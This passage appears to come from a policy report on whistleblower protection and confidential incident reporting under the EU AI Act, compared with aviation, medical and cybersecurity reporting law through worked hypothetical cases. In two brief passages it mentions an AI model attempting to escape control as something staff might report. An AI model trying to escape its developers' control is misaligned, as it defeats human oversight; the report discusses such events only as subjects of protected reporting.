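| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider the Office supervises | Yes | Yes, if they meet the Directive's conditions |
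| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Not at the AI Office | Only if they also meet the Directive's conditions |
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build on another company's model | No | Normally none |

These routes leave out independent security researchers, such as those who exposed OpenAI's part in the RubyGems incident. Such researchers usually don't work for the developer, supply it or build on its models, so none of the AI Office's three forms fits them. They can still write to the Office or publish their findings, but the Directive doesn't protect them against lawsuits if they do.

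### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies that signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promised in Measure 8.3 to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of what this looks like:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns
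- people use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- the company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks

The last example is broader than the Directive because it covers information about *risks*, whether or not anyone has broken the law, and has no geographical limit, so it includes staff in California. But it is only one example of an indicator, so a signatory that dismissed a whistleblower would not automatically break the Code. The Code also doesn't give the employee a right to sue. The example mentions giving information to authorities but not warning one's own manager.

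The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this part of the Code. It sets priorities for all three measures in Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for managing risk, because that measure most needs clarification. Only Measure 8.1 gets a detailed checklist, so companies have less guidance on how to make it safe for staff to speak up.

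People who report AI incidents probably need protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and eight got 10% or less for speak-up culture. Microsoft got 75% for channels that allow anonymity and protect against retaliation. OpenAI got 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit to non-retaliation. These scores measure what companies put in writing, which may not reflect how well they treat their staff or whether staff dare to report.

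### A near miss that breaks no rule

In April 2028, handlers at the dispatch centre corrected 12 dangerous rankings. Suppose an analyst at the software company knows that a competitor uses the same speech recognition, and wants to warn the authority that the competitor's product may fail the same way. His own company has recorded the errors, is investigating them and is within its accuracy limit. He doesn't think anyone has broken the law. If he sends the authority confidential data and his employer disciplines him for it, the Directive probably won't protect him, because he wasn't revealing a breach.

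There is a good case for reading the Directive broadly here. The AI Act's duties on accuracy, monitoring and risk management are so wide that a serious near miss will often suggest a breach of one of them. The reporter needs only a reasonable belief that the information falls within the Directive's scope, and an engineer can't be expected to judge that as a lawyer would. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without formally breaking it.

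The same standard also helps people who report problems with unreleased models. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of AI. But the Commission has said that the duties on advanced models apply throughout a model's life. An employee in Paris who reported an escape like the one in the wiki case could therefore reasonably believe that the Act covered it, even if a court later disagreed.

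The broad reading doesn't protect the analyst, though, because he doesn't believe there was a breach. The rule on the purpose of the law won't help him either. The European Union describes it as covering "abusive practices", and a company that honestly investigates its errors isn't engaging in one. The broad reading also makes it harder to learn about safety, because it rewards people for presenting every near miss as somebody's breach. Colleagues who expect that will be less willing to talk about what went wrong.

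A better solution would be to protect reports of danger directly. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI whistleblowing laws specifically protect disclosures about catastrophic risks. That would help someone who saw a model try to escape, but probably not an analyst reporting 12 misranked calls.

### Contractors and researchers outside the EU

Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects a person only if EU law governs the working relationship. Someone who works from Brazil under an Irish contract can therefore qualify, whatever their citizenship. According to AIWI, an employee in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the AI Office's channel but gets no EU protection from retaliation.

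This is a large gap, because American companies develop many of the most advanced models. The argument for closing it through interpretation is that the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, and the European Union wants protection for the "broadest possible range" of people with inside information. But the Directive works through national laws and courts in the EU, and a court in Dublin can't easily order a company in San Francisco to rehire someone.

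A contractor's protection depends on who retaliates. Suppose a Kenyan firm checks training data for a company in Berlin, and one of the firm's workers reports the Berlin company to the AI Office. If the Berlin company cancels the firm's contract in response, the firm could argue that it is protected under the Directive, which covers retaliation against a reporter's employer. If the Kenyan firm dismisses the worker, she would probably have to rely on Kenyan law.

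People outside the EU may have protection under local law. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI developers, includes whistleblower protections. Californian law determines whether those protections cover a report to a regulator in Brussels. For many people outside the EU, the AI Office's promise of anonymity matters more than the Directive.

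### Reporting one's own mistake

In 2028, the engineer at the recruitment company again releases an update without running the four-hour test. The company may not punish a colleague, or the engineer herself, for reporting this as a breach of the AI Act. But it may still punish the engineer for skipping the test, even if she reports the breach herself. Article 21(4) of the Directive leaves other liability in place unless the conduct was necessary to reveal a breach, and skipping the test did not reveal one.

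Lawmakers knew that EU aviation and shipping laws protect workers who report their own honest mistakes, since they mentioned this in a recital of the Directive. But they did not include a similar rule for other industries.

The reversed burden of proof helps the engineer somewhat. If the company dismisses her soon after she reports, it has to prove that it did so because of the skipped test. That will be difficult if everyone on the team skips the test and she is the only one to lose her job. But the company can meet the burden by disciplining the whole team, and her colleagues would then know that her report had led to their punishment.

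An engineer who notes a mistake in her team's error log, or admits one in a review that the company asked her to write, may not have made a protected report, even though engineers normally discuss mistakes in these places. The Directive requires an internal report to go through the channels and procedures it describes, with a designated person and a duty of confidentiality.

Her safest option is to report through the official channel that the whole team skips the test, because this describes a possible breach by the company and not just her own lapse. She would still have to decide whether to mention that she skipped it herself on Friday.

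## What do aviation, medicine and cybersecurity law protect that the AI Act does not?

An aircraft mechanic in the engineer's position would have far more protection. Suppose he signs off an airliner on a Friday without doing a four-hour inspection that his colleagues also skip. The aircraft stays in the hangar all weekend, and on Monday he finds a loose bolt and tightens it. EU aviation law, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, probably requires him to report this, and it limits what his employer and the state may do to him as a result, whereas the AI Act gives the engineer neither the duty nor the protection.

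### From the hangar to a European database

The regulation covers "occurrences", meaning events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. A loose bolt can therefore count even if the aircraft never left the ground. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, designers and ground staff must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk. Voluntary channels take all other reports, including those about hazards that have not yet caused an event and those from people with no duty to report.

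The mechanic's report goes through these steps:

1. He reports to his company within 72 hours of discovering the problem.
2. A designated person, who handles reports independently, receives it. Other staff may see his name only if an investigation makes this absolutely necessary.
3. The company sends the details to the aviation authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence.
4. If the company's analysis reveals a safety risk, it sends its preliminary results within 30 days and its final results, in principle, within three months.
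5. The authority stores the report without personal details and transfers it to a European database within 30 days. Aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU can read it there.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the 12 dangerous rankings that call handlers corrected in April 2028 would normally stay in the files of the dispatch centre and the software company.

The European Commission (2021) evaluated the regulation and found that readers could sometimes identify the people involved even when reports left out their names, especially in small organisations. Staff also occasionally entered personal data in the database by mistake.

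### What the employer and the state may not do

Besides the ban on using reports to attribute blame and the rule against proceedings over inadvertent breaches, the European Union added two protections that help the mechanic more directly. His employer may not treat him worse because of what he reported. If he faces disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the report against him in them, even if an inspector discovered independently that the inspection was missing.

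Both protections extend to people the report mentions, so the mechanic doesn't expose his colleagues to punishment by writing that his whole team skips the inspection. A colleague who had a duty to report the same event and deliberately kept quiet should lose this protection, according to a recital. That gives each team member a reason to report first.

The authority can still take safety measures such as grounding the aircraft, and the company can still retrain the mechanic. Member states can extend the ban on using reports to cover civil and criminal cases, but the regulation doesn't require this.

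The mechanic loses the protection if he commits wilful misconduct. He also loses it if he seriously disregards an obvious risk, but only if this involves a profound failure of professional responsibility and either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Ordinary carelessness is far less serious and does not remove the protection.

Aviation law is least clear about people who knowingly take a shortcut that everyone takes, which is the kind of mistake the engineer made. The mechanic knew he was skipping the inspection, so his breach may not be "unpremeditated or inadvertent", and the state might be able to start proceedings. He would also lose his protection against his employer if the shortcut is wilful misconduct, which the regulation doesn't define. Such shortcuts are common. Woodlock's *Procedural justice for all* cites earlier research suggesting that 30% to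 40% of aircraft maintenance staff regularly deviate from official procedures.

The protection also depends on national institutions that are often missing. Each member state must name a body to enforce the just-culture rules, but the European Commission found that 11 had failed to do so and opened infringement cases. Only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew whether their country had such a body. Only seven states had any arrangement between aviation authorities and the courts or prosecutors about the use of reports, although the regulation calls for one in every member state. Even so, the Commission found no sign that anyone had used the European database for purposes other than safety.

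Woodlock surveyed licensed maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, who all work under the same EU rules. Worry about the legal consequences of reporting had the most influence in Portugal, while engineers in Sweden were the most likely to find the process fair. The survey can't show why the countries differed, but it suggests that a protective law doesn't by itself make people feel safe enough to report.

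### Journalists and the MH17 reports

EU aviation law is also stricter than the AI Act about keeping reports from the public. In July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Two Dutch media companies, RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws, later asked the Dutch government for information connected with the disaster, and the minister refused, citing the confidentiality of aviation safety information.

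The case (C-451/22) reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which summarised its ruling in the press release *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024). The Court held that the confidentiality is strict and covers all information national authorities collect or draw up to improve aviation safety. It accepted that this can restrict press freedom but found the restriction justified and proportionate. Journalists can still seek the facts elsewhere, and authorities or courts can choose to release information if this is compatible with aviation safety.

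Ordinary government records get less protection. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nederlandse Omroep Stichting and Others v. the Netherlands* (2026), journalists had asked for records of how the Dutch government handled the same disaster. They obtained a considerable portion of the records during the domestic proceedings, and the court found that the Dutch authorities had relevant and sufficient reasons for refusing part of the request.

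The EU's general law on access to documents applies to AI incident reports held by the European Commission, despite the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. The EU exempted the European aviation database from that law. In return, member states must publish an annual safety review with anonymised totals, trends and the action they have taken, so the public learns how often maintenance errors occur but not who made them.

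### NASA and the American pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, credits the crash with leading to the first American reporting system.

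That system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes their identities before sharing the contents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the system excludes.

The FAA also rewards reporting more than EU law does. If it discovers a breach on its own, it will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot reported the breach to NASA within ten days. The breach must have been inadvertent and involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the breach. A pilot who strayed off course can therefore benefit from reporting it even if a controller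 saw it on radar. The EU's rule against proceedings, by contrast, applies only if the authority would not otherwise have known about the breach.

The NASA scheme is one of several. Wei and Heim note that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

Each EU member state can choose its civil aviation authority, its accident investigators or another independent body to receive aviation reports, so the mechanic's report may go to a regulator with the power to punish rather than to a neutral recipient like NASA. The AI Act's choice of recipient is therefore not unusual. Aviation law differs from the Act mainly by restricting what the recipient may do with the report.

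### Medical reporting laws

Denmark's 2003 patient-safety law, which took effect in 2004, requires health professionals to report adverse events, including those that could have harmed a patient but didn't. A report cannot lead to disciplinary measures by their employer, action by the health supervisors or criminal penalties. This protection covers only the consequences of reporting, so a patient can still complain about the event and an investigation can rely on other evidence.

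If the emergency dispatch centre were in Denmark and the handler who accepted priority 3 were a nurse, she could probably report her part in the woman's death under this law. The engineer who knew the software was dropping words could not, because she works for a software company, not in healthcare. Investigators might then get a candid account of how the handler used the software, but not of why it failed.

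The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals as well as their staff. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a specialised, government-listed body with no power to punish. The analysis then becomes privileged, so in most cases courts and regulators cannot demand it or use it as evidence. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting to such an organisation in good faith.

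The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical records, billing records or other original documents. A family suing over a wrong dose can therefore see how much the nurse gave and when, but not the hospital's later discussion of why. A narrow exception allows disclosure in criminal cases, but only after a judge has examined the material in private. In the earlier example of the company's ten-page review, an equivalent rule could have protected the engineer's admission while leaving the software's logs open to the authority and the husband.

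### Cybersecurity law

EU law on digital technology gives companies some protection when they report incidents. Under Article 23 of the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the "mere act of notification" does not increase the notifying organisation's liability. The organisation reports to a national computer emergency team or, where applicable, a supervisory authority, which should give an initial response within 24 hours if possible, and practical advice if asked.

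NIS2 also defines near misses, and Article 30 allows organisations to report them voluntarily. A hospital that stops an attack before it locks any files can tell the emergency team what happened. The team must protect the information, and the report must not create any obligations the hospital wouldn't otherwise have had. These protections do not prevent the investigation of crimes.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, has very similar wording on liability in Article 17(4). It also lets anyone, including independent researchers, voluntarily report security flaws and near misses. This is more than the AI Office offers the researchers who exposed OpenAI's role in the RubyGems incident. However, the protection covers only reporting and wouldn't excuse someone who broke into a computer to find the flaw.

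Manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but Article 17, which contains the express assurance about liability, does not apply until 11 December 2027. On a literal reading, they have to report for 15 months without that assurance. Even so, courts would probably not treat a compulsory notification as an admission.

These assurances are much weaker than they may sound. A company can't incur liability *because it reported*, but neither law expressly stops an authority from using the report's contents as evidence of poor security. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the emergency teams to pass on the information that market surveillance authorities need for their work. The protection resembles the European Commission's assurance about reports on general-purpose models, except that it is in the legislation itself. In practice, the two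 cybersecurity laws add a lawful and confidential place to send near misses.

The table compares the main rules. Its last row covers incident reports under Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act.

| Law | Who receives reports | Near misses | Secrecy | Use restriction | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | The company, then an aviation authority or independent body | Yes, many compulsory | Strict, with no names in official databases | Strong | Wilful misconduct, extreme negligence, national criminal law |
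| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Yes, voluntary | NASA removes identities | Strong, and the FAA waives some penalties | Accidents and crimes |
| Danish patient-safety law | Health bodies | Yes, compulsory for health professionals | Reporter's identity is confidential | Strong for the reporter | Evidence from other sources |
| US Patient Safety Act | Patient safety organisations | Yes, voluntary | Confidential and privileged | Strong, including in most court cases | Original records, some criminal cases |
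| NIS2 | Computer emergency team or authority | Yes, voluntary | Confidential | Weak, since only the act of reporting is safe | Criminal investigations |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Computer emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, voluntary | Confidential, but shared with market surveillance authorities | Weak, as under NIS2 | Criminal investigations |
| AI Act | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | No general duty or channel | Confidential under Article 78 | None for most reports | None needed |

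### Does protection produce more reports?

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where the aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports in 1997 under the freedom of information law. According to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level by 1998. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that air traffic controllers were also failing to report when aircraft came too close to each other, because they feared sanctions.

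A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, made it an offence to reveal a report, and gave immunity to people who reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. At Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, only the safety investigators could open the locked compartment that held the reports. They could give management a name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about someone's competence.

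Naviair received 980 reports in the first year of its new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group that published guidance on just culture in 2004. The new system covered many kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported, such as equipment failures and small deviations from procedure, so the often-cited 65-fold increase compares totals that measure different things. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other are comparable across the two years, and they still roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

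Pilots' reports rose less, by over 75% compared with the earlier voluntary reports, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

The effect of protection can't be separated from the effect of the duty to report, because both started at the same time. Naviair also ran a large briefing campaign, made electronic reporting available and hired investigators who told people what had happened to their reports. Any of these could have increased the number of reports.

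The earlier fall in Denmark is more informative because it followed the loss of secrecy, and no new law had removed a duty to report. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought a case against three controllers after a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Reports from controllers then fell by 50%, as Moxon wrote for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. Both are before-and-after comparisons without control groups, but they suggest that publicity and prosecution can each deter people from reporting, and that the prospect of punishment alone may be enough.

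The evidence for the whole EU covers many more reports but is less direct. The European database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. The European Commission compared these numbers with a forecast based on the years 2009 to 2015 and on air traffic. The number of reports rose well above the forecast, and the reports were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation.

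This design accounts for growing traffic but not for the new reporting duties. It also counts only the reports that reached the database. Some countries had held data back for fear that others would use it to compare their safety records, so part of the increase may have come from authorities sharing more. Many countries don't record which reports were voluntary, so nobody can say how many were.

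People also fail to report incidents for reasons other than fear. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the FAA. Pilots are rarely to blame for hitting a bird, which may partly explain the high rate, but the damage is also hard to overlook. A faulty ranking of job applicants is someone's fault and isn't obvious, so even strong protection might not lead to such a high reporting rate for AI.

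### Does it produce fewer accidents?

More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them, and there is much less evidence that this happens. In the European Commission's analysis, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the aviation regulation took effect. But the rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation began to apply in November 2015, and aircraft, training and other safety rules were changing too.

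The evidence best supports the statement in the Commission's evaluation that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" on whether the regulation achieved its aim of reducing accidents. In the same paragraph, however, the Commission concludes that the regulation contributed to the decrease to some extent. The public summary, the European Commission's *Aviation safety* (2021), mentions only that the regulation improved safety.

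Evidence also suggests that many reports changed little. Fewer than half of the participants in an industry workshop said their analysis of reports had led to preventive or corrective action, though almost all used it for other purposes, such as training. Authorities told the European Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. In another workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives found it unclear what happened to their reports after sending them. An AI authority that received every corrected ranking from every dispatch centre would probably also have little time to analyse them.

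Denmark has one case where it is possible to follow the whole chain from reports to results. Reports showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, and the authority ran a broad safety campaign in autumn 2002. Further analysis found that the problem was confined mainly to a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives these numbers of runway incursions in Danish private aviation:

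| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway incursions | 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

Reported near misses more than doubled in the year after the campaign, perhaps because it made pilots more likely to report, and then fell by over 80%. The fall probably doesn't reflect a general loss of interest in reporting, since the authority still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds in an average year. But training flights at that airport might have become rarer, and there is no comparison with a country that ran no campaign. The figures also come from the authority that ran both the campaign and the reporting system. They make it plausible that protected reports can reduce danger, but they are counts of near misses and don't show that any accidents were prevented.

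### Does the comparison hold for companies?

A mechanic who reports a mistake fears losing his job, whereas a company that reports under the AI Act fears fines, recalls and lawsuits, and can hire lawyers to work out whether staying silent would cost less. Evidence that air traffic controllers report more when they feel safe doing so is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI would respond to immunity.

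The law itself distinguishes less clearly between people and companies, though. The European Union bans using aviation reports to attribute blame, and it did not limit that ban to cases against individuals. Its rule against proceedings over inadvertent breaches isn't expressly limited to individuals either, so an airline could argue that both rules protect it too. The recital explaining the second rule weakens that argument, because it is about individuals who fear incriminating themselves. But other laws openly protect organisations, including hospitals under the US Patient Safety Act and companies under NIS2.

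Germany has gone further than NIS2. Under section 43(4) of its Federal Data Protection Act, an authority may not use a company's data breach notification in proceedings to fine that company unless the company consents. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule is compatible with EU data protection law. Still, the rule shows that a legislature can require a company to report to the authority that fines it and also restrict how the report is used.

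A regulator would give up more by protecting AI companies that report incidents than it does by protecting people who report mistakes in aviation. Aviation authorities license mechanics and approve their employers before they may work on an airliner, and can inspect both afterwards. The authorities keep these controls even when they are lenient towards people who report mistakes. But most providers of AI systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III assess their own systems before release, so an authority may first learn of a problem from an incident report.

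The two regimes also cover different events. Article 73 applies after serious harm. In aviation, that usually means an accident or a serious incident, which independent investigators handle under a separate law, Regulation (EU) No 996/2010. That law protects witness statements but lets a judge or another competent authority release them if the benefits outweigh the damage to safety. Aviation's reports of minor faults, such as loose bolts, have no real counterpart in Article 73. The closest thing in the AI Act is the data on errors that providers collect when they monitor their systems. The case for copying aviation's protection is therefore strongest for information that the AI Act doesn't require anyone to report.

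Secrecy would also harm victims of AI failures more than victims of air disasters. The families of the people on MH17 couldn't read the safety reports, but they knew that someone had shot down the aircraft, and investigators and prosecutors looked into it publicly. Rejected job applicants usually don't know when software has ranked them wrongly. If a law on AI incidents were as strict about secrecy as the aviation regulation, it would need a separate way to inform victims.

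## How can a confidential learning scheme work under the Act?

A company can set up a confidential learning scheme because nothing in the AI Act forbids one. It can promise its staff that it won't punish honest mistakes, and it can keep their names from their managers. But it can't promise that an authority will never read their reports or fine the company over their contents, and it must still submit any report that the law requires.

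### Where the Act leaves room

A confidential learning scheme has the most freedom with events below the Act's threshold for serious incidents. Article 73 doesn't cover failures that harmed nobody, so a company can largely decide how staff report and discuss them. It must still keep its monitoring records and warn an authority if its system presents a risk.

A scheme can also spread the lessons of serious incidents. Providers have to investigate these, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report what the investigation found. An authority can ask for the findings, but other companies whose systems have the same fault may never hear of them.

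Companies may tell each other what they learn. The Act neither requires this nor protects those who do it, and competition and data protection law limit what they can share.

### Protection from fines in a sandbox

The Act protects companies in regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other member states. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, giving priority to smaller companies.

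The prospective provider and the authority first agree on a plan. Under Article 57(12) of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, authorities may not fine the provider for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and the conditions of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If authorities responsible for other laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance, they may not impose fines under those laws either.

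Suppose the company that ranks emergency calls had tested its software in a sandbox in autumn 2027, using recordings of old calls, and found that it ranked too many second-language speakers too low. The company could have shown the authority these results and asked for advice without risking a fine. A company qualifies for the exemption by following instructions, not by disclosing faults, but it could hardly claim good faith if it hid bad results.

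The protection has several limits:

- It covers only administrative fines. If the company tested the software on live calls and a patient died, the family could still sue, because participants remain liable for damage to others.
- The authority keeps its other powers. It can suspend the tests, even permanently, if nothing effective can reduce a significant risk.
- It ends when the company leaves the sandbox, so it wouldn't cover the errors that call handlers corrected in April 2028.
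- Sandboxes are for AI systems. OpenAI's internal tests of a general-purpose model would not clearly qualify.

The wording is also slightly inconsistent, because "providers and prospective providers" remain liable for damage but only "prospective providers" are exempt from fines. A company that already sells an older version of a system would have to argue that it is only a prospective provider of the new one. This argument should succeed, because sandboxes exist for systems that are not yet on the market.

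Some of the lessons from sandboxes reach other companies through annual reports, which national authorities must write and publish in full or in summary. These reports must cover incidents and lessons learnt. The authority also gives each participant an exit report on its results, which becomes public only if the authority and the participant both agree.

### A workable design

For products already in use, a company has to build the protection itself. The ambulance dispatch centre could run a scheme like this:

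1. A call handler reports an error to a nurse who has no say over anyone's pay, shifts or discipline.
2. The nurse checks the same day whether anyone may have come to harm and whether the law might require a report.
3. If the answer is yes or unclear, she immediately gives the facts to the team that deals with the software company and the authorities.
4. She files the facts separately from the handler's thoughts about their own part in the error.
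5. She removes names and other identifying details before the report goes any further.
6. The facts go into the centre's monitoring records and to the software company, and the handler hears what changed as a result.

The first step needs a written promise in which the centre states which mistakes it won't punish and which acts, such as deliberate harm, it will. The promise binds only the centre. Staff may find the promise easier to enforce if it is part of a collective agreement with a union, although this depends on national employment law.

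The centre could also make the nurse its official whistleblowing channel. If the channel meets the Whistleblower Directive's requirements, which an ordinary error log may not, the handler doesn't have to work out in advance which kind of report to make.

General-purpose model developers that signed the Code of Practice can build such a scheme into their risk management. The European Commission explains that the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Staff in monitoring or assurance are better placed to receive reports than the people who own a risk, who may look bad because of them. The Code also requires the company to give monitoring and assurance staff adequate money, personnel, computing resources and access to information.

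Separating facts from reflection does little to keep the reflection from an authority, which can usually demand both because an internal review has little legal protection unless it is a lawyer's advice. The separation mainly controls who reads what inside the organisation, and lets the centre share the facts without exposing anyone. The nurse could also discuss the handler's own part in person and write down only the general lesson, as long as she doesn't leave out a fact that belongs in a mandatory report.

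Removing identities is just as hard. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with AI agents, recommends avoiding free text and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. "Stroke, words missing from transcript, second quarter of 2028" identifies nobody, but an engineer needs to know which words were missing to fix the fault. The paper suggests varying the level of detail depending on whether a report is for publication, for reproducing the fault or for a court. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information from data that an organisation has pseudonymised or aggregated.

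Removing the handler's name does little to hide her identity inside the dispatch centre, because a manager can look up who took the call. The promise not to punish her matters more there than anonymity.

A scheme also has to convince people that it is worth using. Wei and Heim describe how the American railway regulator copied NASA's aviation reporting system, again with NASA receiving the reports. Only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim say one reason the aviation system succeeded is that the aviation regulator involved the industry early in its design.

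The engineer at the recruitment company would benefit from a similar scheme, though she would still depend on her employer to keep its word. She could explain that her team skips the four-hour test because releases happen on Friday afternoons. The company could then shorten the test or move the releases to Tuesdays.

### When does the company know?

Article 73 has no exception for confidential reports. Its deadlines run from awareness of the incident, but the Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts within an organisation.

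The centre should assume that the nurse's knowledge counts as its own from the moment she reads a report, because her job is to receive safety information on its behalf. Otherwise, any company could avoid the deadlines by sending all its safety reports to someone like her, and a court is very unlikely to accept that. The same applies to an outside contractor that collects reports for a company.

The position is less clear when an independent organisation receives reports directly from staff at several companies. If the organisation learns of a death and tells nobody, the software company may not legally be aware of the death, but the software will keep endangering patients. The organisation should therefore have to contact the reporter or the company the same day, before it removes the details that would let anyone trace the event.

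Staff need to know this before they report. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of reprisals also discourages people from using an internal system when the law requires the organisation to pass on their names later. Article 73 doesn't expressly require a company to name the employee who found a fault. The centre can therefore promise to leave the handler's name out of its first report, but it must add that an authority may ask for the name later.

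### A stroke ranked as priority 4

At 19:40 on Tuesday 11 April 2028, a woman calls the dispatch centre about her father, who is slurring his words and can't lift one arm. The local language is her second language. The software omits the words about his arm from the transcript and suggests priority 4. The handler, who heard them, recognises a stroke and changes the priority to 1 within 30 seconds. An ambulance arrives nine minutes later, and the father recovers. The software's suggestion is one of the 12 dangerous rankings that handlers corrected that month.

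| When | Who learns of it | What they record or receive |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 19:41 | The handler | The automatic log shows the software version, the suggested priority and her correction |
| Tuesday, 22:00 | The scheme's nurse | The facts and, in a separate file, the handler's remark that she often accepts suggestions without thinking when the queue is long |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The nurse, after asking the hospital | No sign that the error harmed the patient |
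| Wednesday, 11:00 | The centre's reporting team | The facts without the handler's name, and the reasons why no report is due |
| Thursday | The software company | The time of the call, the software version, the missing words and the correction |
| Early May | The software company's analyst | One of 12 cases in the monthly count, which leads to a new entry in the risk file |
| July | Other dispatch centres, through an independent host | "Stroke ranked too low, words missing from transcript, handler corrected it" |

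The nurse can ask the hospital only if national law on health data allows it. If she gets no answer, she should record that she doesn't know whether the patient came to harm, and ask again later if she can.

The handler's remark is more useful than the log entry because it shows that a different handler, or the same one on a busier evening, might have accepted priority 4. The software company should learn this too, since its risk file already lists uncritical acceptance as foreseeable misuse. The nurse can pass it on as a general observation about busy shifts.

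Nobody has to report this call under Article 73. A new fact could change that:

- **Harm to the patient.** Suppose the handler needed six minutes to notice the error, and on 20 April the hospital says that the delay left the father with lasting damage. The centre must immediately tell the software company and the authority.
- **Discrimination.** If the software's errors with second-language speakers turn out to breach equality law, the company may have to report them.
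- **A dangerous pattern.** If the 12 cases give the centre reason to think that the software presents a risk, its separate duties to warn the authority and suspend use apply.

In the first case, the 15-day limit runs out on 5 May if it starts when the centre learns of the harm. If a nurse held the hospital's news until the scheme's monthly meeting on 4 May, the software company would then have at most one day to report.

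### Sharing with other companies

The software company buys its speech recognition from a supplier that probably has other customers. If the fault is in the supplier's product, a competitor's software may be dropping the same words, and both companies would find the cause faster by comparing cases.

EU competition law limits what competitors can tell each other. Exchanging prices, customer lists or product plans may restrict competition, and some safety information is also commercially sensitive. A company that learns its rival misranks 6% of certain calls might decide that its own 5% error rate is good enough. Wei and Heim say policymakers should clarify how competition law affects the sharing of safety information. Until they do, a cautious exchange would cover the causes of errors and how to fix them, and leave out customers, release dates and error rates for named products.

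The AI Act also leaves data protection law in place. A recording of an emergency call contains the caller's voice and information about a patient's health, so the centre would rarely have a legal basis for giving it to its supplier's competitors. The centre can more freely share facts that identify nobody. In a small town, though, neighbours may be able to identify the patient from "a stroke on the evening of 11 April".

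An independent host with no product to sell and no power to punish, such as a university hospital or a safety institute, could solve part of both problems. Companies would send it their cases, and it would combine them and return only the common causes. Similarly, EU aviation law already lets organisations outsource the collection and analysis of reports to specialised bodies that the authority has approved, although the organisations remain accountable.

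Authorities would probably find it harder to get the host's files than a company's. Their powers to demand documents under the EU's product supervision rules are aimed at companies that make, sell or use the product, and the host does none of these. But a prosecutor or court could still order the host to hand over its files, and authorities could demand the company's own copy. The company can't avoid that demand by keeping no copy, because it has to document its monitoring.

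### What AI developers share now

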